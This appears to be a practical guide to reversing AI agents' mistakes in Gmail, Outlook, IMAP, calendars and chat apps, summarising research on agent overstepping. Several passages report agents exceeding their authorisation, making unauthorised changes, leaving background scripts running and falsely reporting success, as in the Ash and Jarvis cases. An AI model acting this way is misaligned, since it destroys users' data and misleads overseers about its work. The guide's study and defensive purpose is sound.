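The `delete` command permanently removes a message without first moving it to the trash. Google's *Method* page for this command recommends `trash` instead. The `batchDelete` command permanently removes up to 1,000 messages in one request, as Muhammad explains in *Gmail API batchDelete*. The command returns nothing, so the program's own list is the only record of which messages it deleted. Both commands require the full-mailbox scope.

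Archiving in Gmail is a label change, and `batchModify` can change the labels on up to 1,000 messages per request. Google lists TRASH among the labels that can be applied manually, so one request could probably also trash 1,000 messages. Hazik, a product director at Nylas, describes the command as best-effort, meaning that it can change some of the messages but not others. Since a successful request returns an empty response, anyone using `batchModify` to restore messages has to check them afterwards.

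A tool's name doesn't always show which of these commands it sends. In *Gmail "Move to Trash" seems to permanently delete*, an n8n user set up a step to trash a thread but couldn't find it in the trash afterward. Another user replied that n8n's delete operation was permanent but that its trash operation had worked as expected.

For a work or school account, a Google Workspace administrator can restore mail for another 25 days after its 30 days in the trash. The administrator picks a range of dates, not individual messages, so the restored mail may include things the user meant to delete. The process can take several days, and nobody can stop it once it has started. It doesn't bring back drafts, deleted labels or messages from the spam folder. Google Vault may keep mail for longer, but the organisation can only export that mail, not restore it directly to the mailbox.

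It's less clear how long an administrator has to recover a message that an agent permanently deletes on the first day. According to one version of Google's page for administrators, they can recover anything permanently deleted in the past 25 days. According to another, the 25 days start only 30 days after the deletion. The administrator should try immediately and not count on having more than 25 days. Personal Gmail accounts have no administrator to ask.

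### Why archived mail can be harder to put back

Archived messages don't expire, but wrongly archived ones are harder to find than wrongly trashed ones. The trash contains only the past month's deletions, so 300 wrongly trashed messages stand out. Archived mail appears in All Mail, as Obodda (2026) explains in *Decide Whether to Delete or Archive in Google Mail*, so wrongly archived messages are mixed in with everything else the user has ever archived.

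Suppose a user had 40,000 archived messages and an agent archived 200 more. Gmail archives a message by removing its inbox label and doesn't add another, so no label marks the 200 as newly archived. Sorting by date doesn't help either, because Gmail uses the date a message arrived, not the date it was archived.

If the agent archived everything that matched `in:inbox category:promotions before:2025/10/01`, the same search now finds nothing because those messages are no longer in the inbox. Without `in:inbox`, the search finds them, but also finds promotions that the user archived years ago. Someone who had never archived anything could move all the results back to the inbox, but most long-time Gmail users would also bring back mail they had archived themselves.

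### Reconstructing the changes from Gmail's history

Gmail keeps a history of changes to each mailbox, and a program with read-only access can request it. Google's *Method* page for `users.history.list` describes four types of change: messages added, messages permanently deleted, labels added and labels removed. A message that lost the INBOX label without gaining TRASH was archived.

The program has to start from a history ID that predates the accident. Few users will have saved one, but every message carries the ID of the last change made to it, according to a copy of Google's client reference in Chromium's source code. The program can therefore use the ID from an email that arrived shortly before the run and hasn't changed since. It receives 100 records at a time by default and 500 at most, so it has to keep requesting pages until it has them all.

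The records usually contain only message and thread IDs. The program can use an ID to look up the sender and subject of an archived message, but not of a permanently deleted one. The user may then learn that 40 messages are gone but not which ones, although the agent's transcript may still have their subject lines.

According to Google's *Synchronize clients with Gmail*, these records usually last at least a week and often longer, but in rare cases they can disappear after a few hours. If the starting point is too old, the request fails and Google directs the program to download the mailbox again. The new copy has only the current labels, so a user who notices the accident after three weeks may still recover every trashed message but have no list of the archived ones.

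The history also doesn't identify the program that made a change, and its records are in order but have no timestamps. If the user archived 15 messages on a phone while the agent was running, those 15 changes are mixed in with the agent's. Separating them requires the agent's transcript or log.

### Microsoft 365 and IMAP

In Microsoft 365, mail that a user deletes in Outlook normally goes to the Deleted Items folder and stays there until someone empties the folder or the organisation's retention policy removes it. It then moves to Recoverable Items, a hidden part of the mailbox, where the user can still recover it with "Recover deleted items" in Outlook. Mail stays in Recoverable Items for 14 days by default, and an administrator can extend this to 30.

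Microsoft Graph also has a `permanentDelete` command, which moves the message to a part of Recoverable Items that Outlook can't open. An administrator may still be able to restore it until the same period ends, or for longer if the mailbox is on hold. Outlook's Archive button moves mail to a folder named Archive, so a user who already had mail there faces the same sorting problem as in Gmail.

A program that uses IMAP deletes mail in two steps. It first sets a `\Deleted` flag on the message, which stays in its folder. Clearing the flag at this point saves the message. The program later sends the `EXPUNGE` command, which permanently removes every flagged message in that folder, including those flagged by other programs, so an agent trying to delete one message may delete fifty. Many servers offer a version of `EXPUNGE` that removes only the messages on a list. Closing the folder with the `CLOSE`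 command also permanently removes its flagged messages.

After that, the user depends on the mail host's backups or on a copy elsewhere. A laptop that has been off since before the accident may have one. The user should disconnect it from the network before opening the mail program, because the program would otherwise synchronise and delete its copies too.

### Calendar events

Google (2015) added a trash to Google Calendar so that people could reverse mistakes without asking an administrator. A deleted event stays there for 30 days. According to Google's *Delete an event*, each calendar has its own trash, which the user can open only on a computer. Anyone with permission to edit the calendar can restore events from its trash or delete them forever. When an event's creator restores it, the guests have to accept again. If the event's room is no longer available, Google crosses out the room.

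In Google Calendar, a user can restore a repeating event if an agent deletes a single instance or the whole series, but events deleted with the "this and following events" option skip the trash and are permanently lost. An agent told to cancel a weekly meeting from next month onwards would naturally choose that option. Macro's *DeleteCalendarEvent*, a calendar tool for agents, offers it but deletes the whole series by default, which removes more events but is easier to reverse under Google's rules.

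An agent can also remove a meeting that the user was only invited to. Google then notifies the organiser that the user has declined. The event appears in the user's trash only if they can edit the calendar it came from. Otherwise, they will probably need a new invitation.

A single request can delete every event on a primary calendar, according to Google. 4Team, a software company, says in its guide *How to delete Google Calendar(s)* that the events stay in the trash for 30 days, but Google's instructions for clearing a calendar don't confirm this. Deleting a secondary calendar is worse, because Google permanently deletes all its events and everyone who shared the calendar loses them.

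An event that the agent rescheduled isn't in the trash, so the user has to get the old time from a log, an earlier invitation or one of the guests.

Restoring an event doesn't withdraw the notices about its deletion. According to Google's *Events* reference, a program that deletes an event can notify all guests, only those who don't use Google Calendar, or nobody. An older notification setting may let some emails through even when it is off.

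### What can be reversed, and for how long

| Action | Reversible? | For how long | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive in Gmail | Yes, if the messages can be identified | No limit on the message; the history usually lasts a week or more | The user |
| Trash in Gmail | Yes | 30 days | The user |
| Permanent deletion in Gmail | Only in work or school accounts | 25 days, with the starting date unclear | A Workspace administrator |
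| Move to Deleted Items in Microsoft 365 | Yes | Until someone or a policy empties the folder | The user |
| Removal from Deleted Items | Yes | 14 days by default, up to 30 | The user or an administrator |
| `permanentDelete` in Microsoft 365 | Sometimes | The same period, or longer under a hold | An administrator |
| `\Deleted` flag in IMAP | Yes | Until the folder is expunged | Anyone with access to the mailbox |
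| `EXPUNGE` in IMAP | Not through IMAP | As long as a backup exists | The mail host |
| Delete an event or a whole series in Google Calendar | Yes, but guests must reply again | 30 days | Anyone who can edit the calendar |
| Delete "this and following events" | No | – | – |
| Clear a primary Google calendar | Unconfirmed | Possibly 30 days | Possibly anyone who can edit it |
| Delete a secondary Google calendar | No | – | – |

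If an agent trashed and archived mail in a work account on 1 September, the history could be gone by 8 September. The trashed mail would stay in the trash until about 1 October, and an administrator could recover it until about 26 October.

### Restoring 300 trashed and 200 archived messages

With a good log, restoring the mail takes little judgment. In this invented example, the software that sends commands to Gmail logs the time, message ID, action and the message's current labels before each change. An entry might read "18:02:11, message 18c1f2, trash, INBOX and UNREAD". The log for the run lists 300 trashed messages and 200 archived ones.

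All 200 archived messages and 260 of the 300 trashed ones had been in the inbox. The user had archived the other 40 long before, and the agent trashed them only because it trashed whole threads.

A short script first reads the current labels of all 500 messages and finds that six of the 200 archived messages are now in the trash. The user found those six in a search last night and threw them away on purpose. The script leaves them in the trash.

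The script then sends 300 `untrash` requests, one for each message the agent trashed. Next, it adds the INBOX label to 454 messages (260 plus 194), which fit into one `batchModify` request. It should label individual messages rather than threads, because a label added to a thread goes on every message in it, including old ones that the user had archived.

Since `batchModify` returns nothing, the script reads the labels again. There should be 454 messages in the inbox, 40 in the archive and 6 in the trash. If only 450 are in the inbox, the script repeats the request for the other four. If the agent also marked mail as read, the log shows which messages need the UNREAD label back. It's sensible to run the script on five messages first.

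### Why "undo that" is unreliable without a log

If the user asks the agent to undo its work, the model needs the IDs of the messages it moved. Compaction may have removed them from the context window, or they may never have been there, because a shell loop can pass IDs straight from a search to the trash command without printing them. OpenClaw's transcript would then contain the loop but not the message IDs.

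The model would have to guess which items to restore from a new search, which has the difficulties described above. It could easily restore everything in the trash, including what the user had deleted deliberately, and report that the inbox was back to normal. The user would also have to give the agent back the write access it had just misused.

Recovering mail and calendar events doesn't require the model if there is a log of what the agent changed. At most, the model can write the recovery script, which the user or someone else can read before running it. The software must write the log itself rather than rely on the model's notes, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. If the software can't log a change, it shouldn't make that change.

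### Research on undo for agents

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27. Some of those 27 only correct the agent's own memory, and even fewer can reverse an effect on the outside world.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. They classed 115 of the 203 tools that change something as irreversible. These are draft judgements made with AI assistance and are open to dispute. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools, also with AI assistance, the new ratings matched the original ones for only 75. For 67 of the other 73, Sufi chose a less reversible class.

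Their conditions for an exact restoration are useful for a mailbox. The earlier state must be on record, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An archived message meets these conditions if the log has its old labels. Once a guest has read the notice that a meeting is cancelled, the meeting can no longer be restored exactly.

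Waghmare and Sufi also tested ways of reversing an agent's edit to a text file. When someone had edited the file after the agent, restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased that person's work in all eight cases. A second method, which left the file alone if it had changed since the agent's edit, always preserved the later work but also left the agent's mistake in place. A third method, which merged the versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when they were in separate paragraphs, but stopped without merging when they were on the same line. The tests were small and used invented files, but a script that restored all 500 messages without checking their current labels would make the same error as the first method, because it would also restore six messages that the user wanted in the trash.

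Another test involved closing and reopening browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Chromium and Firefox restored text in plain text boxes, but Safari did not, and none of the three restored unsaved text in rich-text editors. An agent that works through a browser could lose a half-written email by closing its tab if the mail site hasn't saved a draft.

Other researchers return the agent to an earlier checkpoint. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the model's context and its working environment together, and keeps notes from the failed attempt. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can request a rollback by giving a reason, but the request itself can't change the environment. This would be a good arrangement for email too. The agent would request the repair, and ordinary software would use the log to make it.

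A checkpoint on the user's machine doesn't include Gmail. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, where only some actions can be undone. If only the context were rewound after an inbox deletion, the mail would stay in the trash and the agent would lose its record of having put it there.

Agent software can also plan how to undo an action when it plans the action itself. SagaLLM, a 2025 system described in *POLAR* (2026), works out a compensating step for each part of a job and runs those steps in reverse order if the job fails. *POLAR* derives the recovery steps before the user approves an action, so the user can inspect them. For an inbox cleanup, the approval prompt could then include "To reverse: untrash 300 messages, possible for 30 days". A `batchDelete` request in a personal account would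 have no recovery steps to show, and the software could refuse to send it.

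## Taking back sent emails, invitations and chat messages

A user needs access only to their own mailbox to restore a trashed email. An email that an agent has sent by mistake is also in the recipient's mailbox, and whether the user can remove it from there depends mostly on who runs that mailbox.

### Why a sent email can't be called back

The sender's mail server passes an email to the recipient's server, which stores its own copy. The two servers often belong to different organisations, and the protocol they use has no command for removing a message that the recipient's server has accepted. Deleting the email from the Sent folder removes only the sender's copy. By then the recipient's phone may have shown the first lines in a notification, or a forwarding rule may have sent the email to someone else.

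Gmail shows an "Undo" button just after a person sends an email. Ask Leo!'s *How Does “Undo Send” Work?* explains that Gmail delays sending the email, and the button cancels it during the delay. The user can set the delay to 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. Levine's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (2023) adds that the default is five seconds and that a cancelled email reopens as a draft. University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns that there is no other way to recall an email once the delay ends.

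An agent that sends email through Gmail's programming interface probably gets no delay. Google describes the delay only for email sent from a browser or the Gmail app. Even if Gmail did delay the agent's email, the user would have no "Message sent" notice to click on. A user can check by setting the delay to 30 seconds and having the agent send an email to a second address of their own. If it arrives almost at once, the delay doesn't apply. An agent that controls a logged-in browser uses the ordinary Send button, so the delay should apply there, but it only helps if the user is watching that browser.

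### Outlook's recall

Outlook can remove an email after delivery because Microsoft runs both mailboxes. According to Microsoft, this works only if the sender and the recipient have Microsoft 365 work or school accounts in the same organisation and the recipient hasn't opened the email. Personal accounts such as Outlook.com instead have a delay before sending, much like Gmail's.

Microsoft's online mail service tries to recall an email for up to 24 hours, according to the software vendor CodeTwo. The sender gets a report with the result for each recipient, usually within five minutes, though it can take more than half an hour if there are thousands of recipients. Even when the recall fails, the report shows who still has the email and needs a correction. Recall doesn't work for colleagues whose mailboxes are on the organisation's own servers.

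Recalling an email can help if an agent sends a half-finished report to a colleague at night, but not if it sends the wrong quotation to a client at another company.

### Time limits in chat apps

A chat company provides both the sender's and the recipient's app, so it can make the recipient's app delete a message. The limits for people in this table come from Apple's *Unsend or edit a message on Mac*, the consumer organisation Which?, Telegram's *Taking Back Our Right to Privacy* and Slack's *Edit or delete messages*.

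| Service | A person can withdraw a message for | What the recipient still sees | Can an agent withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMessage | 2 minutes | A note that the sender unsent a message | Possibly, by operating the Messages app |
| WhatsApp | About two days | "This message was deleted" | Some tools can on a linked personal account |
| Telegram | Any length of time, in private chats | Nothing | Yes, for 48 hours if it is a bot |
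| Slack | Any length of time, unless the workspace restricts it | The message disappears | Yes, if its own account posted the message |

Unsending an iMessage removes it from the recipient's device only if that device runs a fairly recent system, such as iOS 16 or macOS 13. Apple doesn't let users unsend SMS, MMS or RCS texts. The user has to open a menu for each message, so the two-minute limit leaves little time when many go out at once. If Boyd's 500 messages had all gone out at the same moment and he had needed five seconds to unsend each, he could have withdrawn about 24. Each of those would have left a note in the conversation.

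When WhatsApp introduced the feature, senders had seven minutes to delete a sent message and got no notice if the deletion failed (Fortune, 2017). The limit later rose to just over an hour and then to two days and 12 hours, according to Gulf News. Which? gives two days, so it's safer not to rely on the extra 12 hours.

What a WhatsApp agent can take back depends on how it connects to WhatsApp. ChatDaddy, which sells a shared inbox for WhatsApp, lets customers edit and delete messages from personal accounts linked by QR code, but says that Meta's interface for businesses doesn't support editing. OpenClaw also links to a personal account, so the user can delete a message from their own phone even if OpenClaw's tools can't.

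On Telegram, people can delete any message in a private chat for both sides, including messages they received. According to Telegram's developer reference, bots can delete only messages sent less than 48 hours ago, up to 100 per request. If the agent wrote to someone from its own bot account, the user isn't part of that chat and can't delete the message in their own app. The user would have to send the deletion request with the bot's token, so they would need to do this before deleting the agent's credentials.

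In Slack, a person at a computer can unsend a message within 15 seconds with a keyboard shortcut, or delete it later. Workspace owners can restrict deletion to themselves and administrators, according to Slack's *Manage permissions for message editing and deletion*. A program with a bot token can delete only messages that bot posted, and one with a user's token can delete only messages that user could delete, according to Slack's *chat.delete method*. The agent also needs a tool for deleting messages. Gumloop, an agent vendor, tells users in *How Do I Make My Agent Delete Slack Messages It Posted* to switch on a separate deletion tool and give the agent links to the messages. Even after a message is deleted, the employer may have a copy, because Slack lets an organisation keep all messages and track edits and deletions.

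### Calendar invitations

An invitation is usually an email that a calendar program can turn into an event. The organiser's calendar withdraws it by sending each guest another message, a cancellation. A guest who overlooked the invitation may first learn of the meeting from the cancellation.

Canceling an event without notifying the guests is risky when some of them use another calendar service. Their calendars have separate copies of the event, which will probably stay there, so a guest might travel to a meeting that isn't happening.

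Cancelling a meeting doesn't take back what the invitation revealed. If the agent invites someone from a supplier to an internal meeting called "Ending the supplier's contract", that person can read the title in the invitation and perhaps again in the cancellation. If the other guests belong at the meeting, it is better to remove only the wrong guest than to cancel, so that the others don't have to answer a new invitation.

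It's more confusing for guests when the agent has cancelled a real meeting. They have an invitation and a cancellation, and restoring the event may send them another invitation. A short note from the user, such as "The meeting is on, Thursday at ten as planned", is clearer than the notices alone.

### Drafts, a delayed outbox and a check on new recipients

It is safest for the agent to save every email as a draft, which the user reads and sends. Gmail's programming interface has separate calls for saving a draft and sending it, according to HexDocs' *GoogleApi.Gmail.V1.Api.Users*, so the software can give the agent a tool for saving drafts but none for sending them. The access token will still allow sending, so it has to be stored where the agent can't read it.

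A delayed outbox holds each message for a fixed time and then sends it unless the user cancels. Google (2019) added scheduled sending for Gmail users, with a "Scheduled" folder where the emails wait. Developers answering a forum question, *Can I set up delayed email delivery using Gmail's API?*, say that programs can't use this feature and need their own queue. Slack provides a queue that programs can use. According to Slack's *chat.deleteScheduledMessage method*, a program can delete a scheduled message until 60 seconds before it posts, so a ten-minute delay leaves nine minutes to cancel.

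Like the sending limits, the outbox has to run outside the agent's control. If the machine was offline when messages were due to be sent, the software should prompt the user to review them when the connection returns, since some may be out of date by then.

A second confirmation for new recipients takes less effort. Before sending an email, the software checks whether the user has written to that address. If not, it shows the full address and waits for the user to agree. This could have caught the border agency employee's misdirected forwarding rule. The list of known addresses should come only from emails that the user wrote or approved. Otherwise, one wrong email from the agent would add a stranger's address to the list, and the next email to that address would go out without confirmation.

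The table compares the time involved for a hypothetical user whose agent writes 20 emails in an eight-hour day, two of them to new addresses. The user checks the agent's work every 30 minutes. Reading and sending a draft takes 20 seconds, checking the outbox takes 5 seconds, and giving a confirmation takes 10 seconds.

| Arrangement | User's time per day | Delay | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
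| Drafts | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 15 minutes on average | Mistakes the user overlooks while reading |
| Ten-minute outbox | 1 minute 20 seconds | 10 minutes for every email | Mistakes in emails that leave before the user looks |
| Confirmation for new recipients | 20 seconds | Only for two emails | Wrong content, or the wrong person among known contacts |

Nearly seven minutes a day is a reasonable amount of time for most people to spend, particularly since the agent has already done the writing. The outbox and the check on new recipients suit the few routine messages that a user lets the agent send without approval. They work well together because the check is quick and covers addresses, while the outbox gives the user some chance to notice wrong content.

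### How many mistakes the outbox catches

If the agent's emails wait in the outbox for ten minutes and the user looks every half hour, the user can catch at most about one third of the mistakes, assuming they are spread evenly over time. Suppose the user looks at 12:00 and 12:30. An email the agent writes at 12:05 leaves at 12:15, before the user has seen it, while one written at 12:25 is still waiting at 12:30. Only emails written in the last ten minutes of each half hour are still in the outbox when the user looks. If the user recognises four out of five mistakes on sight, the share caught falls to about 27%.

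In general, the share of mistakes a user can catch is at most the length of the delay divided by the time between looks. A 30-second delay, Gmail's longest, would let the same user catch at most one mistake in 60, and a five-second delay one in 360. These delays work for people because they often notice a mistake just as they press Send, but when an agent sends the message, nobody is looking at that moment.

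A 30-minute outbox would hold every email long enough for the user to see it at least once, but it would delay every reply by half an hour and still be too short at night. If the user sleeps from eleven to seven, a ten-minute outbox catches at most about 2% of the mistakes the agent makes in those hours, so it's better to hold overnight emails until morning.

The software could instead notify the user's phone about each waiting email, interrupting them 20 times a day. This would be much like asking for approval, except that if the user missed the notification, the email would be sent rather than left as a draft.

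### After a wrong message

If the message can still be withdrawn, the user should do that first, by hand in their own app, because the time limit can be short. iMessage, for example, allows two minutes. The user should then stop the agent and check the Sent folder and recent chats, because a wrong message is often one of several and the agent may leave some out when it reports what it sent.

The user should tell the recipient and anyone else the mistake affects. If the agent sent one client's price list to another, both clients should get an explanation. If the message contained other people's personal data and the account belongs to an employer, the user should tell whoever handles data protection there the same day, because the employer may have a legal deadline for reporting the disclosure. When someone might act on the message within minutes, as the Meta employee did with the agent's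 advice on the forum, a phone call is better than another email.

A correction should identify the wrong message, give the right information and tell the recipient what to do. For example:

> The price in my 14:10 email should have been £4,800, not £4,200. My assistant software sent the email before I had checked it. Please ignore the earlier figure and let me know if you have already passed it on.

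Recipients still need a correction after the original message is edited or deleted. WhatsApp marks an edited message but doesn't show the earlier wording, according to Meta's *Now You Can Edit Your WhatsApp Messages* (2023). Someone who has already read "Tuesday" may never notice that the message now says "Thursday". On Telegram, a deleted message leaves no trace, but a person who read it can still turn up on the wrong day. If the message contained a password, the user should change the password, even if the recipient promises to delete the message.

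The user should write and send the correction personally. The agent may still be relying on the error that caused the mistake, such as a misread letter or a wrong account number, and could repeat it in the apology. It may also be wrong about who received the message. Valet was wrong about whose LinkedIn profiles it had posted to, so a correction based on its answer would have reached nobody who needed it. The agent would also need the sending permission that the user has just taken away.

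## Testing a setup before it touches a real mailbox

Yue's agent worked well for weeks on mail she cared less about, then failed on her real inbox. Trying an agent on unimportant mail is still sensible because it exposes wrong credentials, broken searches and a model that misreads simple requests. But a trial like hers can go well without reproducing the conditions that make the agent fail on a real inbox.

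### What a small inbox leaves out

An inbox of 50 messages may never fill the context window, so the user learns nothing about what compaction does to an approval rule.

A small test mailbox also contains few of the messages that are easiest to delete by mistake. Suppose one message in 200 is important but looks like clutter, such as a court notice from an automated address. An inbox of 5,000 messages contains about 25 of these, but a random sample of 50 has only a 22% chance of including even one. An agent that deletes every such message would therefore pass nearly four in five trials of that size.

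The user may also overlook any mistakes the agent does make. Nobody looks for unimportant mail after it is deleted, so "it worked well" may mean only that nobody noticed the missing newsletters.

Researchers' test mailboxes are often small too. Singh and colleagues used one with 65 messages. Styles and Miller used one with 500 in *WorkBench Revisited* (2026). They acknowledge that their results are optimistic, since a real inbox has thousands of old messages and spam.

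### What 30 clean runs can rule out

If an agent completes 30 cleanups without a mistake, its failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. For someone who runs the agent every morning, that rate would mean about three failed cleanups a month. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same probability p of going wrong. The probability of 30 clean runs is then (1 − p)^30, which equals 5% when p is about 9.5%.

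If every test run is clean, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 clean runs. The approximation is inaccurate for very small numbers of runs, but by the exact formula, three clean runs still allow a failure rate of up to 63%.

Repeated runs on the same toy inbox aren't independent. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 24 agent configurations on 30 tasks, three times each. The agents finished the task within the user's authority in 75.7% of runs. If the repeats had been independent, about 43% of task-agent pairs would have succeeded all three times, but 63.6% did. An agent that handles a task well once will probably do so again, so 30 repeats of one easy cleanup reveal little about a harder one.

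### The study that found overstepping in 19.2% of runs

The repeated runs were a small part of the study, which researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill published in October 2026. The study opens with an invented user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which work emails she could archive or delete. The agent lists them but also archives and deletes some. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure even though she loses nothing important.

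Researchers expanded 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks from ten areas of life, including office work, travel and healthcare. Each task has an "authorization contract", which consists of the user's instruction, the criteria for finishing the job and a list of actions that go beyond the instruction. An agent oversteps if it takes any action on that list, even a harmless one. In one task, the agent may consult a programming forum but may not post there from the user's account.

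The test software did not block the forbidden actions, because the aim was to find out whether agents would avoid them on their own. Agents could complete every task without taking a forbidden action. A simulated user answered questions and refused any forbidden action the agent proposed.

Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate at 15.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 (17.9%), Gemini 3.8 Flash (19.6%) and GLM 5.3 (23.7%). The rate also depended on the agent program. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the programs and 18.9% in the third. Raising the reasoning effort made almost no difference to the overall rate.

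The agent finished the task in 92% of the runs where it overstepped, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would have missed most of the oversteps.

The 19.2% covers attacks as well as accidents, because 118 of the 286 tasks contained malicious text such as a forged approval. Excluding those tasks would probably raise the figure. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction, and in 17.6% under malicious ones. The study's ordinary pressures also include an old instruction that still seems to apply, which is similar to the suggestion that Yue's agent fell back on its orders from the toy inbox.

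Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs where they didn't. The study didn't test a remedy, and this doesn't prove that asking helps, since agents may ask more on tasks where they are less likely to overstep. The questions also often came too late. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both overstepped and asked a question, it asked nothing until after the first overstep.

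The study didn't include OpenClaw, and it limited runs to five minutes and 35 turns, far less than a large inbox cleanup might need. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on overstepping in 97, so judging errors are unlikely to explain much of the 19.2%.

### Tests of side effects on email and calendars

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, which are closer to a personal assistant's work. For each task, software compared the agent's changes with the researchers' list of changes the user had authorised. Across eleven models, agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes had effects visible outside the organisation, such as an email to the wrong person.

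In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint. Four of the eleven models sent the reply and also added a comment to a related support ticket. Many people would welcome this comment, and the tests depend on debatable decisions about whether such changes are acceptable. Three outsiders judged 106 possible changes and reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority view matched the software's result 72 times.

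| Test | Tasks | What counts as a failure | Lowest and highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 286 everyday tasks | A listed action beyond the request | 10.5% to 26.6% |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks | Any unauthorised change | 5.5% to 25.9% |
| *ClawsBench*, top five models on OpenClaw | 44 tasks in copies of Gmail, Slack and other services | An unsafe action, such as deleting protected mail | 7% to 23% |
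| Styles and Miller | 690 office tasks | A harmful wrong action | 1.9% to 44.3% |

The 1.9% is Claude Fable 5's result and shows how much agents have improved. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) introduced the office tasks, and the best agent at the time, which used GPT-4, completed 43% of them and caused harmful side effects in 26%. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the tasks and answers have been public since 2024 and newer models may have seen them in training. The researchers have also corrected some tasks since then.

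The choice of tasks explains part of the difference between 1.9% and the higher figures. Each WorkBench task has one unambiguous correct result, while the other tests include situations likely to lead an agent to do more than the user authorised. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made unauthorised changes in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous requests and 8.4% of the rest, so the overall rate depends on the share of ambiguous requests in the test.

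A high completion rate is a poor reason to trust a model with a mailbox. Zhang and colleagues scored finishing tasks and staying within authority separately, and found no correlation between them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* also scored them separately. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each achieved the user's goal in about 88% of its runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Styles and Miller conclude that the models that finish the most tasks also do the least damage, but their scoring partly guarantees this, because a run that causes a harmful side effect can't count as a completed task.

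*Task Success Is Not Enough* also tested an instruction to stop and ask before changing anything the user hadn't named or sending anything outside the organisation, using three models on 115 of the harder tasks. Unauthorised changes fell by 52% to 71%, but 5% to 12% of runs still included one. The share of runs that achieved the user's goal also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points. The instruction was only text in the prompt, so these results don't show how well an approval gate would work.

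### Two weeks with agents that had their own email

Shapira and colleagues studied six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, each running on its own virtual machine with unrestricted terminal access. They describe eleven cases in which something went wrong. These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, and the researchers say they didn't try to estimate one. They were looking for failures, and a single case is enough to show that a failure can happen.

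In one case, a researcher pressed an agent named Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, so it reset the email program on its own machine and reported success. Ash's owner could still see the message in the mailbox on the provider's website, and had to set up the email program again. The researcher applied pressure deliberately, but a false report of success could just as easily follow a friendly request. Checking the mailbox itself shows whether an agent has done what it reports.

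Ash also left programs running. When a researcher asked it to keep watching a file, it started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported "Setup Complete!"

When a researcher asked another agent, Jarvis, for every email from a 12-hour period, it listed six. When asked to check, it found 18. A user who approves a cleanup based on such a list could be seeing only a third of the mail.

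### Why nobody knows the rate for real users

The failure rate for real users can't be calculated from public data, because nobody publishes how many mailboxes are connected to agents or how many runs agents make on them. OpenClaw's claim of 4.5 million new agents a week doesn't help, because many of them may never touch an inbox.

Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. This would be true only if everyday requests resembled their test tasks, which they built from cases where an agent had already gone wrong. The title of SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) makes a similar overstatement, though the article warns that the figure isn't a census of agents in ordinary use.

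Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of someone's requests contain a temptation like those in the study, and that the agent oversteps in 20% of these and 0.5% of the others. Its overall rate would be about 1.5%, far below 19.2%, but for a person who makes ten requests a day, it would still overstep about once a week.

The benchmarks could also understate the risk of some jobs. Zhang and colleagues counted only the actions on their lists, and their runs were too short to show what goes wrong after hours of work. Agents might fail more often during a long cleanup of a real inbox than they did on these tasks.

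Voluntary reports have the opposite bias from tests designed to provoke mistakes. A user has to notice a missing email, connect it with the agent and be willing to admit the mistake in public. If one wrong deletion in a thousand led to a post, ten posts would represent 10,000 deletions, but nobody knows whether the ratio is one in ten or one in a million. The reports also favour dramatic failures and well-known people. Dozens of articles covered Yue's deletion alone, while someone whose agent archived an electricity bill would probably tell nobody. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their 44 cases, all from public sources in English, may reflect which failures people document and share.

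### A full-size copy with planted messages

A user can avoid the main weaknesses of a toy inbox by exporting their mail and importing it into a second account. The agent should have credentials only for the copy, or it might clean up the real mailbox instead.

The copy still contains real people's addresses, so an agent replying to a message in it could write to a real client. The simplest protection is to deny the agent permission to send. The calendar needs its own test, because success with mail may not carry over. Singh and colleagues' best agent passed eight of nine folder tasks but only two of twelve that involved changing a calendar. For calendar tests, the user can invent meetings and invite only their own spare addresses.

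A copy of a real mailbox contains the same private messages, and the agent will send its contents to the company that runs the model. Someone who would rather not share them can fill the second account with newsletters and invented messages until it is about as large as the real one.

The user then plants perhaps 50 messages that the agent must not touch and keeps a list of them where the agent can't read it. *ClawsBench* likewise hides its target messages among filler. Good candidates are messages that age and sender rules tend to catch by mistake, such as receipts, legal notices and dormant threads. Messages the user had to search for in the past year can suggest others, since they have already proved useful. The planted messages should come from many senders and dates, so that the agent reaches some late in the run.

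If the agent leaves all 50 alone, the formula for clean runs gives an upper limit of about 6% on its error rate for such messages. The true limit is higher, because one bad search could remove ten of them at once. The test also covers only the kinds of message the user thought to plant.

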